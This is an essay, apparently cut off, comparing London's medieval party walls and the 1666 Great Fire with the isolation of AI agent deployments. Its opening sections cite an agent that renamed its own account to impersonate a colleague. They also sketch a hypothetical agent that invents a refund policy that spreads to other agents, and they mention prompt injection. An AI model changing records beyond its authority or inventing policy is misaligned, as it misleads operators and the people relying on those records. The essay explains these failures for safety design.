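# Can walls between AI agent deployments contain failures? Evidence from London's party walls and from AI systems

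## What a compartment is meant to do, in a city and among AI agents

Compartmentation means dividing a building, ship or computer system into separate parts so that damage starting in one part stays there. Londoners did this with stone walls between their houses. Companies that run AI agents now do it in software. They give each agent its own files, permissions and restricted workspace, and expect one agent's mistake to stay with that agent. London's history can help show whether such walls keep other agents safe when one fails, because Londoners lived behind party walls for centuries and the Great Fire of 1666 crossed the City in spite of them. The evidence from AI agents is of a different sort, and most of it is very recent.

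### Agents, deployments and an example company

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a database. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the work as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. Ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, surrounds the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness builds the text the model receives, calls the tools, keeps track of the task and schedules checks. Two agents can therefore use the same model with quite different harnesses.

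A deployment is one running installation of an agent, with its own task, data, permissions and user or owner. A firm that starts the same coding agent for ten programmers has ten deployments.

Suppose a retailer sells kitchen equipment online and runs three agents. The customer service agent answers emails and can grant refunds up to a fixed sum. The coding agent edits the web shop's software. The accounts agent matches invoices to orders and prepares payments. The retailer runs each agent in a separate part of its system, so the coding agent cannot open the ledger and the accounts agent cannot access the web shop. But all three use the same language model from the same provider, the same login system, and the same document store, where they read and write company policies and supplier details. A component that several separated deployments use is a shared service.

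Real companies look much like this. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, nearly all the products depend on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The shared document store is ordinary too. When Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose across business functions. Agents working for different people in the same organisation may still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file system that both agents read and write. By that definition, the retailer's agents are linked even if they never send each other messages.

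### Walls, gaps and sandboxes

A compartment, in a building or a computer system, is a part separated from the rest by a barrier so that damage inside it stays there. *The Sleeping Policeman*, Jackman and Passey's article on fire protection for historic buildings, describes two purposes for compartments: to hold a fire in the zone where it began, and to delay its spread until the fire brigade arrives. A wall that resists fire for an hour therefore works well only if somebody puts the fire out within that hour.

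A party wall is a shared wall on the boundary between two properties. A fire break, by contrast, is a gap or barrier that stops a fire because it has nothing to burn. A river can serve as one, and so can a strip of ground where people have pulled down the houses and carted away the timber.

Software has rough counterparts to both walls and fire breaks. A sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach, acts like a wall. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example closer to a fire break. If passwords and access keys never enter the sandbox, nobody can steal them from inside it, whether the trouble began with a careless user, an outside attacker or the model itself.

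Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. The most damage one failure can do before something stops it is usually called the blast radius. Better training and closer supervision mostly reduce the likelihood, while walls are meant to limit the blast radius. The official guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends isolation and segmentation for this purpose. In one of its invented scenarios, which could happen at the retailer, an attacker compromises an outside component that a customer support agent uses, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds because the agents are poorly separated.

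A compartment works only if its whole boundary holds. Jackman and Passey see no point in strengthening a door while the plywood duct beside it still runs unprotected into the next room. For agents, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists five places that need separation: between the agent and its user's input, its tools, the execution of its decisions, and other agents, and between the whole system and outside content. A sandbox acts mainly where decisions are executed, so it does little about a false statement in a document that the agent is allowed to read.

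### Three ways for several compartments to fail

Wang and colleagues follow older engineering usage, in which a fault is a possible cause, an error is a state that has gone wrong, and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. In one of their cases, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. The fault was the decision to rename the account. The errors were a false entry in the staff directory and a false belief that Alex had the question. The failure was that the agent delivered nothing and had changed a record it had no authority to change. Resetting the agent would not have corrected the directory, which was in a separate system that others also used.

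Several compartments can fail independently, from a common cause, or because a failure spreads.

Failures are independent when the failure of one compartment doesn't change how likely another is to fail. For example, a cook leaves a pan on the fire in one house, and a candle falls over in another across the parish. At the retailer, a clerk types a wrong tax rate into the accounts agent's instructions, and in the same month a programmer points the coding agent at the wrong folder. These slips are unrelated, so a wall does its whole job if it keeps each one where it began.

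A common-cause failure occurs when several compartments fail because one thing acts on all of them. A drought, for example, dries out timber in every street at once, and sparks that would have died in a wet year start a dozen separate fires, none of which lit another. For the retailer, suppose the provider issues a new version of the model that confuses the day and the month in dates. The customer service agent turns down refunds that are still in time, the accounts agent pays some suppliers late, and the coding agent schedules a price change for the wrong day, even though no agent passed anything to another.

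The three symptoms look unrelated, a problem nuclear engineers know well. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), a common-cause failure needs both a cause and a coupling factor, a condition that exposes several components to that cause. Components can be coupled by a common design or a common maintenance crew, and they need not fail in the same way or at the same time. In one of the Commission's examples, poor control of procedures leaves one valve with a wrongly set switch and could leave its twin with badly fitted packing. Checking the twin's switch would miss the packing fault. At the retailer, the coupling factor is the model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns more generally that if a few similar models power most AI agents, the agents will tend to share weaknesses and biases. It adds that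 developers train different models on heavily overlapping data. A second supplier may therefore bring less variety than the retailer hopes.

A spreading failure is a failure in one compartment that causes failures in others. Fire gets into the roof of one house and passes over the party wall into the next. At the retailer, a customer complains about a damaged mixer, and the customer service agent finds no rule for the case, so it makes one up that grants a full refund without a return. It saves the rule in the document store, where the accounts agent reads it as company policy and starts preparing payments. Both sandboxes worked, since neither agent opened a file that was off limits to it. An attacker could start a similar failure with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Jing and colleagues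 point out that a local failure can become a failure of the whole system because agents can forward, summarise and store each other's messages.

Correlated failures is the wider term for failures that occur together more often than chance would produce, whether they share a cause or spread from one to another. Engineers disagree on how to separate these two kinds. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, opens with the complaint that no standard definition exists. *Dependent Failure Analysis*, a chapter of the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, a British handbook on reliability and maintainability, lists cascade failures separately from common-cause failures. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an unintended cascade as a possible shared cause.

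Distinguishing failures that spread from failures with a common cause is more useful for judging walls, because the remedies differ. Closing a link can stop a failure from spreading, but it doesn't fix a flaw that every agent already has. Some cases are still hard to classify. If a power cut takes down the retailer's login system and all three agents stop, their failures have a common cause. If a bad edit by the coding agent takes down the login system, the failure has spread, because one compartment's failure helped to cause the others.

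People behind a sound wall can still lose a great deal, because a wall only acts on what tries to cross it. In a common-cause failure, nothing crosses. If ten copies of one flawed model run behind ten good walls, the owner still has ten failures. Each may stay within its own blast radius, but the owner bears the combined loss. The walls themselves can be the common cause if the company built every sandbox from one faulty template.

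Failures can spread between AI agents through the openings they need to do their work. A householder does not need a door into the neighbour's kitchen, but an accounts agent that could not read the company's policies would be safe and nearly useless. Someone therefore gives it access, and a false policy can reach it by the same route as a true one. There may also be less time to respond. A party wall can hold back a fire until people arrive with water, whereas Reid and colleagues warn that a failure among agents can spread through a system faster than a human can intervene.

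### What would count as evidence

"Partitions contain failures" can mean that a failure on one side of a wall does not spread to the other, or that dividing a system keeps the total loss small. A model update that makes all three of the retailer's agents fail is strong evidence against the claim about total loss, but it is no evidence against the narrower claim about spread.

The best support for the narrower claim would be a failure that began in one compartment, had a real chance of spreading to its neighbours, and left them unharmed while similar compartments without a wall were damaged. Support for the claim about total loss would also include evidence that failures in separate deployments coincide no more often than expected by chance. Damage to a neighbour counts against both claims, whether it came through the wall or around it. If several compartments fail together behind intact walls,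 that counts against the claim about total loss.

A quiet year is almost no evidence that a wall works if no serious failure began behind it. A healthy neighbour is also weaker evidence than it looks. When poor maintenance causes one emergency generator at a nuclear plant to fail and its twin then passes a test, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts do not treat the twin as safe from the same cause, because the poor maintenance could have affected it in some way the test did not reveal. Plant operators often dispute this, and the Commission itself describes its approach as a decision about process, made while better methods are lacking. A passed test is surely some evidence, but it is much weaker than proof that the two machines have no cause of failure in common. The same applies when a coding agent runs normally all afternoon after the accounts agent has started muddling dates.

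London's historical record covers several centuries of walls and fires. It can show how far fires spread and how often people recorded a big one. But chroniclers were far more likely to record a fire that burned half a parish than one that stopped at a neighbour's wall, so the record probably undercounts the fires that walls stopped. Building materials and firefighting also changed over those centuries, which makes it hard to attribute outcomes to the walls alone.

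Researchers can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much protection disappears as failures become less independent, but they have to measure how dependent the failures of actual agents are. Controlled experiments provide the cleanest measurements, because researchers can give agents the same model or different ones, open or close a channel between them, and see what changes. However, the tasks in these experiments are usually smaller and tidier than a company's everyday work, and the models tested soon go out of date.

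Operators know their systems better than outsiders do, including failures nobody else saw, but they choose what to publish and have products to sell. An operator's description of its design is therefore good evidence of what it built but weaker evidence that it works. Admissions of mistakes deserve more trust, and Anthropic's account includes several under headings that begin "Risk we missed".

Records of outages and incidents show how systems failed in real use, often with a detailed account of the cause. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a kind of wall always holds. Estimating how often walls fail would also require a count of the faults they contained, which companies seldom publish.

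## London's party walls before 1666: the rules and the fire record

Historians call London's medieval rules on party walls the Assize of Buildings. "Assize" means both the rules and the hearing at which City officials applied them. According to the preamble in the 1863 English translation (in British History Online's *Additions to the Chronicles*), the rules were meant to calm boundary quarrels between neighbours. Much of the text concerns rainwater, cesspits and windows, and fire appears late, as a reason for favouring stone.

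### The wall between two houses

When two neighbours wanted a stone wall between them, each gave a foot and a half of land, and together they paid for a wall three feet thick and sixteen feet high. That was presumably high enough for a two-storey house, according to *London Assize of Nuisance, 1301-1431*, Chew and Kellaway's (1973) edition of the court rolls on such disputes. The neighbours could build higher if both agreed. If only one wanted the extra height, he could raise the half on his own land at his own cost, as long as he did the other no damage.

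Some neighbours were too poor to share the cost of a stone wall, and others didn't want one. If a cloth merchant wanted a stone wall and the candle-maker next door could not afford to share the cost, the candle-maker had to give a strip of land three feet wide, twice what a willing partner gave. The merchant then built the whole wall on that strip at his own expense. In return for the land, the candle-maker owned half the wall and could rest his timbers on it. He had to give the land even if a building already stood on the strip, unless that building's wall was also of stone. Nobody could use the rule to narrow a neighbour's doorway or shop.

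Householders liked to have arched recesses in these walls to use as cupboards. Each recess could be up to one foot deep, so the rules allowed a three-foot stone wall to be only one foot thick where two neighbours had recesses back to back. Once the wall was up, neither owner could pull down part of it, thin it or cut new recesses without the other's consent. Similarly, a man with corbels (projecting supports that carry beams) in his neighbour's wall could not move them or add more.

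These clauses protected one owner against the other. They did less for people further down the street, who also depended on the wall in a fire but had no say if both owners agreed to thin it.

The clauses also did not require the wall to rise above the roofs on either side. Owners could rest floor and roof timbers on it. One clause covers a wall whose whole top lay under one owner's roof and timber, where a fire in the roof would already have been on top of the wall.

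### Complaints and enforcement

A householder who wanted to use these rules asked for an assize in the Husting, the City's main court, and the mayor set a date within the next eight days. Twelve elected men, or most of them, went with the mayor to the site, heard both sides and settled the dispute there. In later copies of the text, the twelve are aldermen, the senior members of the City's government.

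The rolls that Chew and Kellaway edited begin in 1301 and show the routine well. Hearings took place on Fridays. On the Wednesday before, the sheriff or his serjeant summoned the defendant, with two neighbours as witnesses. A hearing could normally proceed with the mayor and six aldermen present. Each side could send one excuse for absence, which delayed the case by a fortnight. Defendants used this far more often than plaintiffs. A neighbour could also halt building work by giving the sheriffs a pledge that he would pursue his complaint.

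The loser had forty days to put things right. If he did nothing and the winner complained, two or three of the twelve were to inspect the site. The sheriff then fined the loser and did the work at his expense. The usual fine was 40 shillings, which the sheriff kept. Chew and Kellaway doubt that enforcement was easy. Winners normally waited between three and nine months before complaining, and in one case they waited five years. The rolls record only one of these follow-up inspections.

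Aldermen were not builders, and by 1301 the City had begun to swear in master masons and carpenters, known as viewers, to inspect walls for them. The London Record Society's *London Viewers and their Certificates, 1508-1558* (1989) traces the viewers into the sixteenth century, when a private client commonly paid five shillings for a visit. Their measurements could be precise to a quarter of an inch.

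Cases under the Assize began with a complaint, so nobody had to measure a party wall that both owners were happy with. Only a freeholder could bring a case, so a tenant for a term of years who was worried about a wall had to persuade his landlord to act. Neighbours who complained about a chimney mostly objected that it overhung their land, and rarely raised the risk of fire. The court dealt mostly with property disputes, and any protection against fire was a by-product.

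### How old the rule was, and whether stone was compulsory

The preamble dates the Assize to 1189, when Henry fitz Ailwin was supposedly mayor, but his term probably began in 1192 or 1193. The oldest surviving copy of the full text dates from around 1274. Chew and Kellaway found the text so badly arranged that they suspect its compiler combined several sources. They suggest the compiler may have taken the 1189 date from the clause on cesspits, which exempted pits older than the first year of Richard I's reign. Londoners also liked stories that made their customs look ancient.

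There is better evidence for the wall clauses. A collection of London customs from the reign of King John, who died in 1216, contains them in very similar words, with the same measurements, foot-deep recesses and arrangement for a poor neighbour. *History of Building Regulations*, a short guide to the records, therefore treats only "earlier than 1216" as certain, though it gives 1189 as the usual date. Whittick's *The Origin of Building Control in London* dates the first written regulation to 1274, which is too late for the wall clauses.

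The rules may well date from the twelfth century, but these texts do not support an eleventh-century requirement. Whittick mentions signs of building control in Anglo-Saxon London but concedes that nobody can now prove it. The Assize suggests otherwise, because its compiler described an older city built mostly of wood and roofed with straw, where one burning house could destroy most of the town. According to the compiler, citizens turned to building in stone after the fire of King Stephen's first year, around 1135, which spread from London Bridge as far as St Clement Danes.

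Later writers also disagree with the text about whether stone was compulsory. One editor, in a collection of documents on Project Gutenberg, wrote that the rules required stone for party walls but let owners build the rest of the house from any material. Victorian London's *Houses of Old London* states that every house had to be of stone, including its party walls, but that Londoners rarely obeyed.

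The wording of the Assize is milder than either. Its first wall clause applies when two neighbours "wish to build" in stone. A later clause gives owners of stone walls a benefit so that citizens "might be encouraged to build with stone". A man with his own sixteen-foot stone wall could let rain run off his roof onto the land next door, and his neighbour had to carry it away. Such an incentive would have been odd if everyone already had to build in stone.

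The rules are therefore better read as encouraging stone walls than as requiring them. However, a householder whose neighbour wanted a stone wall generally couldn't block it and might lose three feet of land, which may explain why later writers called stone compulsory. The court's decisions also suggest that stone was optional. When an earth wall fell into ruin, the aldermen sometimes ordered a stone replacement, but more often they let the owners rebuild in earth. Most of these were garden walls, so the decisions are weaker evidence about the walls of houses.

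If stone was optional, the City never had a complete set of fire compartments. A row could have three feet of stone between one pair of houses and a timber frame between the next pair.

### The roof rules of 1212

City leaders were much stricter about roofs, which wind-blown cinders can set alight even where party walls separate the buildings. In July 1212 a fire began in Southwark, south of the Thames. Historic UK's *Great Fire of London 1212* describes how it burned most of Borough High Street and reached London Bridge. High winds then blew red-hot cinders across the river onto wooden, straw-roofed buildings at the bridge's northern end, and the fire spread from there into the City.

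The decree that followed regulated roofs, where cinders land. Anyone who built in the City had to roof with tile, shingle, boards or lead, not reed or rush. Owners of existing reed and rush roofs had eight days to plaster them, and the aldermen were to demolish any left unplastered after that. The decree also required the mayor and sheriffs to make safe or pull down wooden houses that endangered neighbouring stone houses in Cheap, the City's great market street.

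Other orders helped prevent fires or fight them. Bakers and brewers could not burn reeds, straw or stubble at night. Owners of cook-shops on the Thames had to plaster and whitewash them inside and out. Every alderman had to keep a hook and cord, presumably for pulling down burning roofs, and the citizens thought it proper for each house to have a tub of water at the door. The decree also closed unlicensed alehouses unless their owners were willing to build in stone.

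The roof rule applied to every builder, whether or not a neighbour objected. The City's wards, districts headed by aldermen, added breaches of it to the offences they investigated, and evidence survives of people still being reported in 1377 and 1422. But compliance was patchy. In 1302, ninety years after the decree, Thomas Bat promised before the mayor to indemnify the City against fire and to tile his roofs. His agreement is in British History Online's *Memorials*. According to Chew and Kellaway, the houses had straw on them and the City gave him about five months to make the change.

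### Four centuries without a large fire

Major fires were common in London before 1212. Chew and Kellaway count perhaps five in less than 150 years. William fitz Stephen, who described the city in about 1173, wrote that its only pests were "the immoderate drinking of fools and the frequency of fires". But Garrioch (2016), in *1666 and London's Fire History*, looked for fires that burned at least forty or fifty houses and found none between 1212 and 1633.

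Chance is unlikely to explain such a long gap. Five fires in 150 years is one every thirty years, and at that rate we would expect about fourteen in the 421 years from 1212 to 1633. If large fires occurred at random at a steady rate, the probability of seeing none would be below one in a million. At half that rate, which allows for an overcount of the early fires, it would still be only about one in a thousand. The calculation is crude, but it is strong evidence that something about the city had changed.

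Fires still broke out, but something generally kept them small. Garrioch notes two that the diarist Henry Machyn recorded, one at Holborn in 1559 and another at Barbican in 1563.

The historian Derek Keene's essay *Fire in London*, which Garrioch uses, credits the medieval building rules, and party walls especially. The most direct testimony for this view comes from the compiler of the Assize, who wrote that fires had often destroyed many buildings before reaching a stone house and going out there, so that one house saved many of its neighbours. This is useful evidence because the fires were already spreading when they reached the stone. But the compiler named no particular fire and was recommending stone at the time. The passage also describes complete stone houses roofed with thick tiles. Such a house had stone on every side and a roof that would not catch fire, whereas a party wall between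 two timber houses left their fronts, backs and roofs exposed to fire.

Tiled roofs are a strong rival explanation for the quiet period. The ban on thatch came at the start of that period, covered the whole City and dealt with the way the fire of 1212 had crossed the river. Thatch had let fire pass from roof to roof above the walls and had given flying cinders somewhere to land several streets away. A party wall could at best reduce the spread between neighbours. Since the wall clauses and the roof rule both appear in the record by 1216, we cannot tell from the dates alone which did more.

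The materials of ordinary houses may have helped too. Schofield (1991), in *The Construction of Medieval and Tudor Houses in London*, found that builders mostly used oak for the frame and filled the gaps with lath and loam under a skim of plaster. In a contract of 1369, the main posts measured up to 14 by 12 inches. Thick oak chars slowly and plaster keeps flame off the wood for a while, so these houses, though far from fireproof, gave the people next door some time to respond.

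London was also smaller for part of the period. *Growth, Modernisation and Control* (Keene 2001) puts its population at perhaps 80,000 in 1300 and no more than about 50,000 from the Black Death until the early sixteenth century. The area inside the City walls became less densely built up, and fewer hearths and more gardens would surely have meant fewer large fires. But this cannot explain why no large fire is recorded between 1212 and the plague of 1348, while London was growing to its medieval peak.

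Neighbours who fought fires with hooks and buckets probably made every other safeguard work better. A stone wall that only delayed a fire still gave them time to pull off burning roof timbers and carry water. Because the walls and the firefighting worked together, it makes little sense to credit them separately.

Some fires may be missing from the record. A short chronicle of Stephen's reign has only two lines on a fire that burned St Paul's, so a chronicler might easily have left out the loss of forty houses. This concern is most serious for the thirteenth century. The City kept far more records from the early fourteenth century onwards, so several large fires are less likely to have gone unrecorded after that. Missing sources might explain the absence of one or two fires, but probably not fourteen.

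Schofield's evidence on the walls themselves is the hardest to reconcile with Keene's view. Over time Londoners tended to build stone party walls thinner than three feet. By 1600 most houses in the City had timber frames, and stone party walls were uncommon. Of the London houses that the surveyor Ralph Treswell drew in 1610–12, very few had any stone walls and none had four. Brick had replaced stone in many uses but was not yet prominent. So for at least the last few decades before 1633, London had no large fire even though it lacked many of the walls that were supposed to have prevented one.

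Stone walls probably stopped some fires, particularly in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, when more of them stood and more had their full thickness. But nobody has compared streets with stone party walls against similar streets without them, and the surviving documents may never allow it. The record gives good support to the precautions as a whole, including roofs, plaster and water as well as stone, but much weaker support to party walls alone.

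### How the protection decayed

The court rolls record damage to party walls from the start of the fourteenth century. Neighbours pierced the walls to insert beams and corbels, built pigsties against them, and let sewage from cesspits seep into them. Several stacked firewood against a neighbour's wall. The owner who sued complained that the wood was ruining the wall, but it would also have fed any fire that started beside it.

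Houses then grew taller than a sixteen-foot party wall. Three-storey houses became common during the fourteenth century, and by the 1650s some houses on Cheapside, the later name for Cheap, had five full storeys with garrets above. Schofield infers from the lengths of timber on sale that a standard storey in 1602 was about 8 feet 6 inches high. Five such storeys would be more than 42 feet high, so a sixteen-foot wall reached less than halfway up. Unless the owners had paid to raise it, only timber and plaster separated the upper floors of neighbouring houses. The timbers had also generally become thinner since the fourteenth century.

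Population growth caused all this building. Garrioch describes a rise from about 120,000 people to 400,000 before the Great Fire. Keene also describes rapid growth, from about 80,000 in 1550 to 200,000 in 1600. Landlords added storeys in the centre, where Keene thinks densities reached a level that Britain has probably not seen before or since. Outside the city walls, poor families moved into converted sheds and stables. Garrioch links the rapid growth to shoddy construction.

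Growth on this scale overwhelmed the old method of enforcement. The City had four viewers, and their certificates under the Stuart kings were more deferential than those of their predecessors. The London Record Society editor sees a hint of decline in them. Owners of forbidden buildings could also pay a fine and keep the building, which was profitable if the rent was worth more than the fine. Paying it did nothing to reduce the fire risk to the neighbours.

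In 1633 fire destroyed some forty houses at the northern end of London Bridge. It was the first large fire in Garrioch's record since 1212, and others followed before 1666. Garrioch blames the growth of overseas trade as well as worn-out walls, because merchants were storing new kinds of highly flammable goods, above all along the river. The medieval rules covered thatch, cooking fires and the wall between two houses, but not warehouses full of goods that burned far more fiercely than an oak frame.

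## How the Great Fire crossed the City and where it stopped

The Great Fire started a short walk from those riverside warehouses, in the house where the baker Thomas Farriner had his oven. The house was in Pudding Lane, which ran uphill from Thames Street. The fire broke out in the early hours of Sunday 2 September 1666, burned until Thursday and destroyed most of the City. Enough Londoners wrote down what they saw for historians to follow the fire from street to street and examine what happened when it met a wall, a wide street or a gap.

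### From one bakery to 13,200 houses

*Where Did the Great Fire Begin?* (Gerhold, 2015) uses later surveys to place the bakehouse at the back of Farriner's plot, beside a small yard where he stacked bundles of brushwood. Farriner insisted that he had left everything safe that night, but he usually kept fuel next to the oven so that it would be dry enough to light in the morning (Porter, 2016, *London's Great Fire and its Aftermath*).

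The fire moved slowly at first. A witness later claimed that it took an hour to spread from Farriner's house to the adjoining ones, and a next-door neighbour had time to carry out his goods. Nobody recorded what stood between the two houses, so it is unclear whether a wall slowed the fire. Londoners failed to put it out even though they had about as much time as a good fire wall might have given them.

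The usual emergency measure was to make a fire break by pulling down nearby houses. The Lord Mayor, Sir Thomas Bludworth, reportedly refused, asking "who shall pay the charge of rebuilding them?" According to a later judgement that Porter cites, the fire could no longer be contained in that wind once fifteen or sixteen houses were alight. That judgement was made in hindsight, when many people wanted to blame Bludworth, but the fire's early growth makes it plausible. The naval official Samuel Pepys wrote in his diary entry *Sunday 2 September 1666* that his maid had heard by morning of more than 300 houses burned. If she was right, the fire had burned about fifty houses an hour. Over the next three days it averaged around 180 an hour. A larger fire has a longer edge and reaches more new houses every hour, so each hour of delay meant that more houses burned in the next. Bludworth was pulling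 houses down by the time Pepys found him, before noon on Sunday, but he complained that "the fire overtakes us faster than we can do it".

A gale from the east drove the fire along Thames Street and up into the City. By Tuesday night it had reached the Temple, the lawyers' quarter about a mile west of Pudding Lane. It spread much more slowly against the wind. In Pepys's entry for *Wednesday 5 September 1666*, his wife wakes him at two in the morning because the fire has reached Barking Church, at the bottom of their lane. The church was only about a quarter of a mile east of the bakery. In three days the fire had gone roughly four times as far with the wind as against it, probably mostly because of the wind, though demolition near the Tower also contributed.

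The gale slackened on Tuesday night and Wednesday. According to Harvey's *An Historical Narrative of the Great and Terrible Fire of London*, a 1769 pamphlet that collects older accounts, a few people could then put out the fire in many places. It was out by Thursday, but that evening it broke out again at the Temple, apparently because sparks had fallen on some wooden buildings. The king's brother, the Duke of York, stayed there all night and had the surrounding houses blown up.

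All the sources put the number of houses destroyed at 13,200, probably because they rely on the same survey. According to Archer's *Facing up to catastrophe*, the fire burned 373 acres inside the City walls, about 85 per cent of the area there, and 63 acres outside them, or 436 in all. Archer counts 86 parish churches lost or badly damaged, Porter counts 87 destroyed, and the surveyors' certificate that Harvey prints gives 89. Archer lists 44 halls belonging to the livery companies, London's trade guilds, while Porter lists 52. Estimates of the total loss run from £8 million to almost £11 million, when the government's yearly revenue was set at £1.25 million. Porter reports at least six known deaths and estimates that between 65,000 and 80,000 people lost their homes.

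### Ways past a party wall

Most houses probably had no stone wall in the fire's way. *The London Gazette*, the government's newspaper, described the district around Pudding Lane as "close built with wooden pitched houses". The schools' history site Teaching History 100 describes most of London's buildings as timber-framed or timber with some stone or brick. The surveys from half a century earlier also recorded few stone walls. But nobody counted party walls just before the fire, so the share of houses that had one is unknown.

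Where a stone wall did stand, fire could go through holes in it, and neighbours had been setting beams into party walls for centuries. No account from 1666 describes fire coming through a wall this way, though it would have been hard to see. The best clue comes from the site of Farriner's bakery. When City surveyors visited the empty plot in 1679, they found neighbours' windows looking into it and a door opening onto it. Gerhold explains that the surveyors thought the neighbours had no legal right to these, except for the windows onto the yard where Farriner had kept his brushwood. Those windows belonged to houses built after the fire, but the exception suggests that earlier houses also had windows overlooking the yard.

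Fire could also pass above the wall. A sixteen-foot party wall came less than halfway up the tallest houses, which had six floors counting the garret. Harvey describes the wind carrying fire from the bottom of a house to the top "in a moment". Once the upper floors were alight, a wall of that height no longer shielded the house next door. This route is an inference from the heights of the walls and houses. No witness describes fire passing above a particular wall, but it very likely happened many times.

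Party walls stand between neighbours on the same side of a street, so they could not stop fire from crossing it. Many houses had jettied upper floors, each projecting further over the street than the one below. Royal building rules of 1620 and an Act of 1657 were meant to prevent jetties in new houses, and Porter notes that fire prevention was one of the Act's stated aims. According to Harvey's pamphlet, the narrow streets helped the fire spread and kept fire engines out, and flames from opposite windows joined into one mass that filled the street.

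Yet the fire also crossed Cheapside, one of the City's broadest streets. King Charles II mentioned this in his declaration on rebuilding, issued the same month, which appears in The National Archives' *Charles’ II plan to control building in London after the fire*. He wanted the main streets wide enough to protect one side when the other was burning. Harvey says the fire crossed Cheapside because it was already arriving from another direction and because burning houses fell across the street. Jetties must have made it easier for fire to cross a lane, but fire could also cross a street without them.

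The evidence is strongest for burning debris. On Sunday afternoon Pepys was in a boat on the Thames, where "a shower of firedrops" nearly burned his face. He insisted that the drops set light to houses up to five or six doors apart. Harvey describes burning flakes crossing several streets that day. The rumours of arson also support these accounts. Some Londoners suspected foreigners or Catholics of throwing fireballs because they saw several houses catch fire at once, some way from the main blaze. Falling embers are a much better explanation, and a parliamentary committee found no weight in the stories of a plot. An ember that lands five houses away has passed over every party wall in between, however thick or well kept the walls are.

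The damage to churches shows most clearly how good masonry fared. Pepys saw a steeple catch fire at the very top and burn until it fell. St Paul's Cathedral was stone on the outside, with no houses close around it, and according to Harvey it too caught fire at the top. The lead on its roof melted, and beams and masonry crashed through the floor into the church below. The heat also damaged stone directly. Harvey reports great flakes peeling from the cathedral's walls. The Museum of London used melted pottery from a shop in Pudding Lane to estimate that the temperature there reached up to 1,250 °C.

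No building in the burnt area survived intact above ground, but the stone churches, and especially their towers, were only partly destroyed (Schofield, 2011). So the walls were often still standing after everything that could burn had burned. Pepys saw the churches filling with goods that people had brought there for safety, which added fuel inside them.

### What made every house easier to burn

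The Great Fire was a spreading failure because it started in one place and passed from building to building. But several common causes had already weakened the whole City, making each house more likely to catch fire when its neighbour did and less likely to be saved.

Drought had dried out the timber. Porter describes a dry spell in south-east England that began in November 1665 and was still going on when the fire broke out. July and August were also warmer than in any of the previous seven years, the only earlier years with measurements. On the day the fire began, the Essex clergyman Ralph Josselin wrote of "a wonderfully dry season" in *Diary of Ralph Josselin (Private Collection)*, before adding his note about the fire. Pepys thought that after so long a drought everything would burn, "even the very stones of churches".

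The gale also affected every house, though not equally. It put everything west of the bakery in danger and gave people to the east more time. It also carried embers over places where people were trying to stop the fire. On Sunday afternoon Pepys was hopeful that the fire could be held at two points on the waterfront, but then the wind blew it inland behind those points.

Householders had also filled their cellars with fuel for the winter. Cavert (2016), in *Remembering the Great Fire of London, 350 years on*, estimates that perhaps 50,000 tons of coal lay in the area that burned. That would average nearly four tons for each house destroyed. Coal adds heat once a building is alight, but it does much less to explain why the disaster came in 1666, because London stocked up every summer and war with the Dutch had made deliveries harder that year.

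The water supply failed within hours. According to Harvey, water from the New River, the channel that supplied London from Hertfordshire, unexpectedly stopped, and the water engine at London Bridge was already out of order. The fire then burned the engine down, and the pipes it fed soon ran dry. The engine resembled the retailer's login system described earlier, because many streets that had not yet caught fire depended on this one machine. Once it burned, people far from the flames had less water to defend their houses.

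Too few people were also fighting the fire. Every London parish had hooks, ladders and buckets, and fire engines were widespread by the 1660s. But on Sunday Pepys watched for an hour and saw nobody trying to put the fire out, because everyone was moving possessions. Carts and fleeing families then blocked the streets. The king set up eight fire-posts to organise the work, but the men at the Coleman Street post had to abandon it as the flames approached. *The Gazette* reported that some people thought the result might have been much better if the inhabitants had fought the fire instead of saving their own goods.

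Goods from overseas are the least familiar of these causes and the most important to Garrioch's argument. London had long had crowded timber houses, open hearths and dry summers, so these cannot explain by themselves why large fires returned, but much of the flammable merchandise stored along the river was new. Pepys listed pitch and tar in Thames Street, and warehouses of oil, wine and brandy. Harvey adds hemp, flax, rosin and sugar.

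Archaeologists have found some of this merchandise in a Pudding Lane cellar. Museum of London Archaeology (MOLA) describes twenty burnt barrels that still contained pitch, and Milne and Milne, who published the excavation, found that burning pitch had discoloured the cellar floor. The London Museum places the shop a couple of doors from Farriner's bakery and argues that the barrels would have carried the fire to the warehouses on the Thames. We know from the barrels that the fuel was there and that it burned, but not when it caught fire or whether the blaze would have stayed small without it.

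Garrioch's argument explains the start of the disaster better than the rest. Stores of pitch and oil near Pudding Lane could have turned a manageable fire into one that nobody could approach within a few critical hours. By Tuesday the flames were in Cheapside and at St Paul's, well away from the wharves, and the wind, the dry timber and the size of the fire may have been enough to keep it spreading. Later history gives his argument some support, though. He counts fifty or more large fires in London in the two centuries after 1666, so replacing the burnt timber houses did not end such fires.

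### Where the fire stopped

At London Bridge the fire reached a gap that an earlier fire had left. According to Gerhold's *The story of Old London Bridge*, a maidservant left a bucket of hot ashes under a staircase overnight in 1633, and every house on the northern part of the bridge burned down. Porter adds that nearly eighty more houses burned in the parish at the end of the bridge.

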